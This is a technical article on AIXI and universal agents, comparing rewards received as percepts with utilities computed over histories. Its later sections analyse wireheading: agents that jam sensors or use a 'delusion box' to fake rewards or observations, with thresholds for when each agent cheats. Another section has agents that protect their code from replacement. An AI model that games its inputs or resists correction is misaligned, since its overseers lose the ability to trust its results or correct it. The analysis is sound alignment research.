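# Reward as a percept versus utility over histories or world models in universal agents

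## The history-based setting: actions, percepts and the universal agent

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of agents that must learn to act well in environments they initially know almost nothing about. Its central object is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a reinforcement learner. At every step it receives a number, called the reward, and it picks its actions to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

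Every agent in this theory maximises some quantity, but the designs differ in where that quantity comes from. In Hutter's design, the environment computes a reward and sends it to the agent as part of what the agent perceives. In other designs, the agent computes a utility itself, either from the history of its actions and perceptions or from a model of the world inferred from that history. The difference matters because an agent may find it easier to interfere with the quantity than to do the work that the quantity was supposed to track. All of these designs share one mathematical framework.

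### The cycle of action and percept

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment responds with a percept $e_t$, which is everything the agent receives in that step. In the standard setting, which Leike (2016) sets out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data sent over a network, and the observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

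The history is the full list of actions and percepts up to some time step, and $h_{<t}$ stands for the history before step $t$. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history. An environment, usually written $\nu$, is the corresponding rule for percepts: $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ is the probability of the percept $e_t$, given the history and the agent's latest action. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole series of percepts, with $e_{1:t}$ as shorthand for $e_1$ to $e_t$:

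$$\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \nu(e_1 \mid a_1)\;\nu(e_2 \mid a_1 e_1 a_2)\,\cdots\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment predicts, from the actions, which it merely takes as inputs.

Most reinforcement learning research assumes a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. A chess position roughly meets this condition, but a camera image usually does not, since it leaves out whatever is behind the robot or happened an hour ago. The history-based setting instead lets the next percept depend on the entire past. The drawback is that learning algorithms for Markov decision processes typically rely on visiting the same state many times, whereas a history grows at every step and so never recurs.

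Leike still requires finite sets of actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1, which ensures that a best policy exists. The setting also treats the agent and its environment as separate, interacting only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but, as Leike notes, often false of agents in the real world, because the world contains the hardware they run on.

### How a belief updates on a history

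An agent that does not know its environment can assign probabilities to several candidate environments. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives an example of calculating the probability of a history's percepts under one candidate. The agent can take action $a$ or $b$, and the percept is either 0 or 1. Whatever the agent does, the environment produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The probability that it produces the percepts in the history $a,1,a,0,b,1$ is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

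Now suppose a second candidate in which actions make a difference: action $a$ leads to the percept 1 with probability 0.5, and action $b$ with probability 0.2. The agent begins by giving each candidate a weight of one half. After each percept it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that the candidate had assigned to that percept, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one.

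| Action and percept | Probability, first candidate | Probability, second candidate | Weight of first candidate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.615 |
| $a$, 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.390 |
| $b$, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.719 |

The third step changes the belief most because the two candidates' predictions differ most after action $b$. An agent that had only taken action $a$ would have learned more slowly.

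The weighted average of the candidates is a Bayesian mixture, written $\xi$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the weight that the agent gives to environment $\nu$ before it has seen anything. The mixture is formally an environment too, since it assigns a probability to each next percept. After the three steps above, the mixture assigns percept 1 a probability of 0.716 if the agent takes action $a$ and 0.631 for action $b$.

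### The universal mixture

AIXI's belief is a mixture of this kind over roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate. (Some of these programs stall and never print another percept, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one.) This class is infinite, so the weights cannot all be equal. AIXI gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each additional bit halves the weight.

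Suppose that the shortest program for the first candidate above took 10 bits and that for the second took 12. Real programs would be much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The first candidate would start with four times the weight of the second, and after the same three percepts its share would be 0.911 instead of 0.719. This initial advantage is a fixed factor, but the ratio of the weights changes again with every percept to which the candidates gave different probabilities. A complicated environment can therefore overtake a simple one if it keeps predicting better. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the construction to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

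An equivalent definition uses only deterministic programs as candidate environments. It sums $2^{-\ell}$ over all programs that print the given percepts when fed the actions, where $\ell$ is the program's length. This also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The value of a policy is the expected total of weighted future rewards that it obtains. Leike shows that if the true environment is in the class, an agent that keeps following some policy will, with probability one, come to estimate that policy's value correctly. This guarantee does not cover courses of action that the agent never tries. If the mixture wrongly assigns a low value to one of them, the agent may avoid it for good and never discover the mistake. The result also leaves open how the agent behaves in the meantime. That behavior depends on the choice of programming language,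 since a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Leike constructs languages, and hence starting weights, that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

### AIXI in one line

AIXI is the agent that maximises expected total reward under the universal mixture. With $e$ for each pair of observation and reward, Hutter's formula for its action at step $k$ is:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[r_k + \dots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

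The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program, $\ell(q)$ for its length, and $U$ for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum is the universal mixture's probability for that series of percepts. AIXI also learns through this condition. The percepts before step $k$ have already happened, so any program that would have printed different ones is excluded.

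The square bracket holds the total reward from the current step $k$ to the last step $m$ of the agent's lifetime. To its left, sums that average over the possible next percepts alternate with maxima over the available actions, since the agent chooses its actions but not its percepts. They alternate because the agent sees the percept of step $k$ before it chooses its action at step $k+1$, so that choice can depend on the percept. Hutter compares this to how a game-playing program looks ahead through moves and replies. The $\arg\max$ returns the action that starts the best plan. AIXI takes that one action, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation.

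The calculation cannot be carried out in practice. With only two actions and two percepts, looking ten steps ahead involves over a million possible futures. The last sum poses a deeper problem because it ranges over infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will ever print the required percepts.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter called this the theory's major drawback and proposed a reduced agent that considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$. Even that agent needs computing time of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. In 2012 Hutter still described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that some procedure could produce guesses at AIXI's action that eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could tell when they had settled. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although an agent whose value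 is within a chosen margin of the best possible is. Rougher approximations run on real computers, and Hutter reports that one learned Pacman and a simplified form of poker without being told the rules.

AIXI is best understood as a theoretical reference point, and researchers still use it as one. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) wrote a 500-page textbook on the theory, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) treat AIXI as a useful model of powerful goal-driven systems, but they construct a different universal agent that predicts its future rewards directly and keeps no model of its environment. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), including Hutter, use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence. They also concede that the gap between AIXI and current practice is significant,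 and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

The idealisation is particularly useful for studying motives. When an ordinary learning system does something its designers did not want, it may have a bad objective, or it may have learned or planned badly. An agent with unlimited computing power does not plan badly, so if its starting weights are reasonable, the objective is the first place to look for an explanation of unwanted behaviour. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau defend the study of incomputable agents on similar grounds, arguing that only such agents can guarantee finding the best strategy.

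### A recursion for any utility function

AIXI's formula has the reward built into it. Ring and Orseau use a more general scheme in which the objective is a replaceable part, and Hibbard adopts it with small changes of notation. With $e$ for the percept, it reads:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid ha)\, v_t(hae)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

An agent in this scheme has three adjustable parts:

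- The belief $\rho$ gives the probability of each next percept. It may be the universal mixture or any other belief.
- The utility function $u$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history $h$.
- The horizon function $w$ determines how much the utility of a history of length $|h|$ counts for an agent that is making its choice at time $t$.

The first equation gives the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ by averaging the values of the histories that could result. The second gives the value of a history as its weighted utility plus the value of the best action available from there. The agent takes the action with the highest value. If $w$ falls to zero after some step, later steps don't count, and one can compute all the values by working backwards from that step. Hibbard also allows weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the future, so that every future step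 still counts.

AIXI is the case in which $\rho$ is the universal mixture and $u(h) = r_{|h|}$: the utility of a history is the reward in its latest percept. Let $w$ equal 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards. Substituting the two equations into each other repeatedly then collects the rewards $r_k + \dots + r_m$ in one bracket and multiplies the probabilities of the successive percepts together. Their product is the probability of the whole percept series divided by the probability of the part that has already happened. The divisor is the same for every action, so it has no effect on which action comes out best. What remains is Hutter's formula, exactly so if the belief's probabilities for the next percept sum to one. (Ring and Orseau's own reward-seeking agent differs slightly, in that it always looks a fixed number of steps ahead and has no fixed final step.)

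In the two-candidate example, changing $u$ changes the agent's action while its belief and planning stay the same. Suppose the agent plans one step ahead after the history $a,1,a,0,b,1$. If the percept is itself the reward, the agent takes action $a$, which yields a 1 with probability 0.716, against 0.631 for action $b$. If its utility is instead 1 whenever the latest percept differs from the one before, the agent needs a 0, because the last percept was a 1. It therefore takes action $b$, which yields a 0 with probability 0.369, against 0.284 for action $a$.

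Ring and Orseau place few limits on what $u$ may be. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes their kind of general agent as hinting at a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously. AIXI uses $u(h) = r_{|h|}$, so anything that raises the reward in the percept raises the agent's utility, including wireheading. Wireheading means obtaining high reward or utility by altering the signal or its measurement instead of the thing it was meant to measure. The word goes back to rats that Olds and Milner described in 1954. In Hibbard's account, the rats gave up food to keep switching on a wire to the pleasure centres of their brains.

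## Reward as part of the percept

AIXI's utility function only returns the reward in the latest percept, so everything that determines the size of that reward belongs to the environment. Hutter models the environment as a program that writes each reward and observation on a tape for the agent to read. The program also has a work tape that the agent cannot read, so the agent receives each reward without seeing how it was calculated.

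An environment assigns a single probability, $\nu(o_t, r_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$, to the observation and the reward together, so each candidate environment is a hypothesis about both what the world does and what earns a reward. AIXI therefore learns its task in the same way as it learns everything else. Suppose a cleaning robot has received a reward of 1 only once, when its floor sensor read "clean" and its battery was full. A candidate environment that rewards clean readings and one that rewards full batteries both fit this history. The reward received with a clean reading and a low battery would distinguish them.

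### The contrast with a given reward function

In a Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty cans in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Their table of rewards gives a positive amount for searching, a smaller one for waiting, zero for recharging, and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

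A robot that has this table can look up the penalty for a flat battery before its battery has ever run out. Many learning algorithms start without the table and must estimate it, but the expected reward still depends only on the action and on states that the agent observes. In the history-based setting, the reward can depend on the entire past and on parts of the world that never appear in an observation. The agent's only direct evidence about how rewards are determined is the rewards it has already received.

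Hutter had a practical reason for this choice. He argues that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. If the agent learns both, it can serve any task, because changing the task only requires changing the source of the rewards. He also expected that humans would eventually be the part of the environment the agent communicates with, and he wanted them to dictate what is good and what is wrong. The scale of the rewards is largely a free choice. An agent that maximises expected reward values a reward of 0.7 exactly as much as a 0.7 chance of a reward of 1, and *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) shows that rewards of 0 and 1 are enough in many situations, though not all.

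The task must still be specified in whatever produces the reward. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even if it loses the game.

They place the reward computation outside the agent even when it physically happens inside the agent's body. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, and since the reward defines the task, the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. The boundary marks the limit of what the agent controls. An agent may know exactly how its rewards arise and still find them hard to obtain, just as a person may understand a Rubik's cube and be unable to solve it. The boundary is a modeling convention, and a sensor outside it is still a physical object that the agent's actions may affect.

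### Worlds with the same percepts

An agent of this kind is indifferent to any fact that makes no difference to its percepts. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two environments that give the same percept probabilities for every series of actions:

$$\mu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) \quad \text{for all } t,\ a_{1:t},\ e_{1:t}$$

Then every policy has the same value in both. The proof takes two lines. A policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ produces the history $h_{1:t}$ with probability

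$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})$$

and the value of the policy, as Wyeth and Hutter write it in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is

$$V^\pi_\nu = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The reward $r_t$ is part of the history, and the factors $\pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})$ depend only on the policy. The environment enters the formula solely through $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$, which equals $\mu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$ by assumption. The two sums therefore agree term by term.

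The cleaning robot from the earlier example now acts for three steps, each with weight 1, and can sweep or wait at each step. The room starts dirty, and the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its floor sensor reads "clean". In the first world, the sensor works, and each sweep of a dirty room has a 90% chance of cleaning it permanently. In the second world, the room never gets clean, but each sweep shakes the sensor and has a 90% chance of jamming it permanently at "clean".

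| Policy | Expected reward, working sensor | Expected reward, jamming sensor | Expected steps with a clean room, working sensor | Expected steps with a clean room, jamming sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep at every step | 2.889 | 2.889 | 2.889 | 0 |
| Sweep once, then wait | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 2.889 is the sum of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the probabilities that at least one sweep has succeeded by each step. The robot also can't learn from experience which world it is in, because Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of both worlds by the same factor after every percept. If the robot starts out thinking a working sensor is four times as likely as a jamming one, that ratio will never change.

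The argument also applies to two courses of action within one world. Suppose the robot can either sweep the floor or jam the sensor. If both lead to the same probabilities for all later rewards, it has no reason to prefer the clean room. If each attempt at jamming works with probability 0.95, jamming is worth 2.947 against 2.889 for sweeping, and the robot jams the sensor. Alex Mennen's 2012 post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* makes the general point that AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, not parts of the world it cannot observe. The essay *Against rewards over observations* adds that one cannot judge a reward of this kind from the reward function alone. The world's response to the agent's actions determines whether collecting good observations also brings about good outcomes.

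Better sensors are of limited help. Suppose the robot gets a camera that shows the true state of the floor, while the reward still comes from the floor sensor. The robot can now find out which of the two worlds it is in, but its best plan still earns 2.889 in either, because the camera image doesn't affect the reward. An agent that computed its own utility could base it on the image instead, and would then see no value in a jammed sensor. The same proof would still apply to that agent, because $r_t$ can be any function of the history, not just a reward. If some fault corrupted both the camera and the sensor, the two worlds could again produce the same histories and so the same utilities.

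### Turning a history utility into rewards

The camera example suggests that an agent with its own utility function could pursue goals that rewards cannot express. This is mostly false, as long as the reward may depend on the whole history. Any sum of rewards is already a function of the history. For the reverse direction, let $u$ assign a number to every history of actions and observations, and suppose the goal is to make $u(h_{1:m})$ as high as possible at the last step $m$. The environment can then pay out the change in utility at each step:

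$$\gamma_t r_t = u(h_{1:t}) - u(h_{<t})$$

In the sum of these rewards, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes to $u(h_{1:m}) - u(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the empty history. Since $u(\epsilon)$ is the same for every policy, the policy that maximises the expected total reward also maximises the expected utility.

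For example, a household robot begins with a utility of 0.2. It washes the dishes, clears the floor and then breaks a plate. The three steps have weights 1, ½ and ¼.

| Step | Event | Utility of the history | Weighted reward | Reward sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Washes the dishes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Clears the floor | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Breaks a plate | 0.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

The weighted rewards add up to 0.4, which is the final utility of 0.6 minus the initial 0.2.

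In this example, the construction gives the broken plate a negative reward, but Leike's setting allows only rewards between 0 and 1. If every life has the same length, one can add 0.3 to each weighted reward and then scale them all down by a common factor without changing which policy is best. If the interaction may stop early, this adjustment changes the goal, because a longer life accumulates more of the added amounts.

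Dividing by the weight causes the second difficulty. If the weights keep halving, a change of 0.1 in utility requires a reward of 102.4 at step 11 and about 105,000 at step 21. In a life of fixed length, the same shifting and shrinking brings these rewards between 0 and 1. In an endless life, there may be no common factor small enough to do this, because the required rewards can grow without bound, as they do when the changes in utility shrink by a tenth at each step while the weights halve. The utilities of ever longer histories must also converge to the utility of the infinite history.

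### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes, we can think of it as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, with no reference to any particular environment. Their first four conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

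- Completeness: of any two distributions, the goal ranks one higher or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if you rank the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, there is some weighted coin for which a flip between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

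A preference satisfies these four axioms exactly when some utility function over histories represents it through expected utility. Bowling and colleagues then convert this utility into rewards with the undiscounted telescoping construction, so at this point the hypothesis holds trivially. However, they point out that the agent generally cannot compute these rewards from its latest observation. Computing them requires a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

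Practical reinforcement learning mostly uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest experience, and these require a fifth axiom. Write $x$ for one step of experience, meaning an observation and an action, and $x \cdot h$ for the history that begins with $x$ and continues with $h$. The axiom ensures that utility has the form

$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

with $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting this equation for one continuation $h'$ from the equation for another, $h$, gives $u(x \cdot h) - u(x \cdot h') = \gamma(x)\,[u(h) - u(h')]$. An earlier step may thus make a later choice matter less, or not at all, but it can never reverse which continuation is better.

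Many ordinary tasks do need such reversals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must then keep to it. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. The paper's simplest case has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat one action are also optimal.

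Abel and colleagues also sampled tasks at random in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them.

These limits apply to rewards that depend only on the current state. In the grid task, they disappear if the state also records the first direction taken, and in the universal setting the reward can depend on the full history. Wyeth and Hutter note that results of this type typically rest on Markov assumptions that do not apply to universal agents. Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject it because the two policies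 produce identical histories. Their reasoning is similar to the indistinguishability argument, except that it compares two policies in one world rather than one policy in two worlds.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse, and "modal" tasks. Their later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), gives conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks of these types. Utilities over histories cannot express some of these tasks either.

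Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its expected damage at or below 0.5. Route A has speed 5 and no damage, and route B has speed 10 and damage 1, so the robot should choose A. If a coin flip cancels half of all deliveries, and a cancelled delivery has speed 0 and damage 0, the robot should choose B instead. B's expected damage is then 0.5, which is allowed, and its expected speed is 5, compared with 2.5 for A. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so neither a reward nor a utility function over histories can represent the robot's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a similar concern about goals whose parts cannot be compared or traded off against each other. This is a serious objection to putting all goals into one number, but it gives no reason to prefer a history utility to a reward.

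### Who computes the number

Since the two forms can express nearly the same goals, they differ mainly in what computes the value and whether the agent knows the rule. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines the reward as a function of the history, the action and the next observation. A reward signal sent by the environment is then a special case in which the observation includes the signal and the function returns it.

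One advantage of an outside source of rewards is that it can give the agent information its own sensors miss. Bowling and colleagues consider a designer who observes more than the agent does and bases the rewards on those observations. If a robot's dirt sensor is jammed but someone walks into the room and sees the dirt, a low reward can convey this to the robot. The dirty room and a clean one then produce different percepts. A utility that the robot computes from its history cannot take account of the dirt unless some observation reveals it.

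When reward is part of the percept, the agent has to guess what the number stands for. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) asks what a reward of 7 means, and notes that even a complete preference ordering does not determine the reward function behind it. AIXI has a harder problem, because it starts from a list of past rewards and must infer the rule that produced them. Suppose it considers covering its floor sensor with a picture of a clean floor, which it has never done before. An agent with a known utility function over histories can calculate the exact utility of each history that might result. AIXI can only predict which reward would arrive, and if the sensor has worked properly so far, its past rewards fit a rule that rewards clean floors just as well as one that rewards clean readings.

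## Agents that can alter their own inputs: the delusion box

A robot that covers its floor sensor with a picture fools only that sensor, and its camera may still show the dirt. Ring and Orseau considered an agent with a "delusion box", a mechanism that lets it rewrite everything it perceives just before the percept arrives. They thought a capable agent in the real world would probably find something similar, because it would control its immediate surroundings and therefore much of what reaches its sensors. For instance, it might reprogram the hardware that delivers its rewards.

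According to the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before the delusion box paper that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use that channel to train it. The delusion box extends the argument to agents that receive no reward.

### How the box works

The environment now has two parts. The inner environment contains the things the designer cares about, such as the floor and the dirt. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action also has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, \hat a_t \rangle$. The inner environment receives $\hat a_t$ and responds with a percept $\hat e_t$. The box then runs the program $d_t$ on that percept, and the agent receives only the result:

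$$e_t = d_t(\hat e_t)$$

At first the box runs a program that returns every percept unchanged. Suppose a cleaning robot replaces it with a program that sets the reward to 1 and leaves everything else alone. If the inner environment then produces an image of a dirty floor and a reward of 0, the robot receives the same image with a reward of 1. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so nothing in it can react directly to the tampering.

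The inner environment and the delusion box together can be treated as a single environment. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, and must learn this the same way it learns everything else. Let $P(DB)$, or $p$ for short, be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists.

### The reward-seeking agent

The first agent maximises reward as AIXI does, counting each of the next $m$ steps equally.

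To see when it will use the box, compare the average reward per step from using it and from leaving it alone. If the box exists, the agent can program it to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. If there is no box, the attempt may earn nothing, but rewards cannot fall below 0. Using the box is therefore worth at least $p$. An agent that leaves the box alone earns some average reward $\bar r$ if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't. This gives

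$$v_{\text{box}} \ge p, \qquad v_{\text{honest}} \le p\,\bar r + (1-p) = 1 - p\,(1-\bar r)$$

The agent will certainly use the box once $p$ exceeds $1 - p(1-\bar r)$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(2-\bar r) > 1$, or

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and rises to about 0.91 if it earns 0.9, because the agent has less to gain from the box. At $\bar r = 1$ the threshold is 1, so the argument gives no reason to use the box.

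These figures are upper limits because the calculation favours honest work. It assumes that an honest agent earns the maximum reward in every world without a box. If honest work instead earns $\bar r$ in every world, and a failed attempt to use the box earns 0, the agent uses the box when $p > \bar r$. For $\bar r = 0.5$, this lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 0.5. The threshold may be lower still, because the agent sends the box program together with an ordinary action and so can try the box while it continues to clean. If a failed attempt does not reduce the agent's reward, any probability above zero justifies trying, provided that $\bar r$ is below 1.

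Proof-based safeguards would not help either. Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change useful, would also use the delusion box. The machine would judge usefulness by the same utility function, and the box does increase that utility.

The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only its reward. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, but note that the agent, unlike a human user, can still reason and take in information about the world. Later work kept only the delusion box's ability to change the reward, which *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models as a function.

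### The goal-seeking agent

The second agent receives no reward and gets its utility from a fixed function $g$ of its observations. The utility is 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal and 0 at every other step. The agent can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success, so it prefers to reach the goal early. In the notation of the general scheme, $u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|})$ and $w(t,k) = 2^{t-k}$, where $k$ is the step at which the agent reaches the goal.

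Suppose a courier robot has to deliver a parcel, and its designer counts the parcel as delivered when the robot's camera has shown it on the right doorstep in three consecutive images. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal, here 3, and let $\ell$ be the number of actions an honest delivery takes. Each action brings one observation, so $\ell$ is at least $n$.

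If the box exists, the robot can program it to output the three images. This is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-n}$. An honest delivery is worth at most $2^{-\ell}$, whether or not there is a box. The robot therefore uses the box no later than when

$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n-\ell}$$

For the goal of three images, the thresholds are:

| Steps for an honest delivery | Probability of a box above which the robot uses it |
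|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.0078 |
| 20 | 0.0000076 |

If the honest route is as short as the false one, the robot gains nothing by cheating. With a ten-step honest route, it cheats even if it thinks the chance of a box is only 1%. The probability needed for it to cheat falls this fast mainly because the horizon function halves the robot's utility with each step of delay. A shortcut that saves seven steps therefore makes success worth 128 times as much.

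This result suggests that an agent can wirehead even if it computes its own utility and has no outside reward to seize. Nobody has tampered with $g$, and the robot evaluates it correctly, but on false images that the robot itself supplied. The robot wrote the program that produced those images, and it may still assign a high probability to the parcel being in the van. But $g$ takes only the images as input, so this knowledge has no effect on the robot's utility. Hibbard replies that the argument covers only utilities defined from observations, and proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead.

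### The prediction-seeking agent

The third agent gets a utility of 1 when it correctly predicts its next percept and 0 otherwise, with the same horizon as the reward-seeking agent. At each step it predicts the percept that is most probable under its belief. One might expect such an agent to learn a lot about its environment, since it needs a good model to predict well.

With a box, the agent can make its environment easy to predict. Suppose that there are two possible percepts and that every candidate environment is deterministic. The percept the agent predicts then has at least half of the remaining weight, so each error eliminates at least half of that weight. An agent can therefore make at most about 1,000 errors in an environment that starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$. That is still a lot of errors, and Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will discover the box long before it has learned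 the rest of the environment. To discover the box, it only needs to recognise one feature that many candidate environments share.

Once the agent places more than half of its remaining weight on environments with a delusion box, it can program the box to output the same percept forever. All of those environments will then produce that percept, so the agent predicts it. If the box exists, the prediction is always right.

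Unlike the reward-seeking agent, this agent and the courier robot have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau think this makes them more like human addicts. Of the four agents in their paper, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn little from the output of its own program.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the first half of the paper, nothing can damage the agents or switch them off, so they risk nothing by using the box. The second half removes this protection.

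In an earlier companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment can read the agent's code but not change it. The paper also introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of an extremely high reward to an agent that makes itself unable to do anything except one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, but if it has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

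In the delusion paper, the environment can also write the code. An idealised, infinitely fast computer runs the agent, but the code itself is stored in the inner environment. The action gets a third part, $a_t = \langle d_t, \hat a_t, c'_t \rangle$, where $c'_t$ is the code that the agent proposes for its next step. The environment returns the code $c_t$ that will actually run, which may be different. This changes how the agent plans. It can no longer assume that it will choose the best action at every later step, so it has to work out what each possible future code would do:

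$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\,\big], \qquad h' = hae$$

Here the percept $e$ includes the new code $c$, and $c(h')$ is the action that this code takes after the history $h'$.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 if its code is still the original code $c_0$ and 0 otherwise. Learning about its environment helps this agent avoid danger, but in some environments the agent will stop exploring. For example, action 1 might be harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent is sufficiently confident of this, it never chooses action 0 again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

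Ring and Orseau then describe a special case in which the optimal reward-seeking agent, which already knows its environment, behaves exactly like the survival agent. In this case, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The agent can also keep a copy of the true reward among its ordinary observations, so it loses no information by altering the reward.

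This agent sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 while it has its original code, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. The reward therefore depends on the same condition as the survival agent's utility, namely whether the original code is running, although the two definitions of that condition differ by one time step. The agents also have the same horizon, so they make the same choices. The cleaning robot, for example, can still see how dirty the floor is, but the dirt matters to the robot only if it helps predict whether someone is about to change the robot's code.

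Ring and Orseau expect the result to hold more widely, and to apply in the limit to agents that are still learning. This is plausible where losing the code means losing control of the box, but the equivalence depends on what the replacement code does. The formula above applies the agent's present utility function to whatever happens after the change, so if the simpleton left the box delivering a reward of 1 forever, the agent would value that future exactly as much as its own survival. Such an agent protects its code only because it needs the code to keep the reward high.

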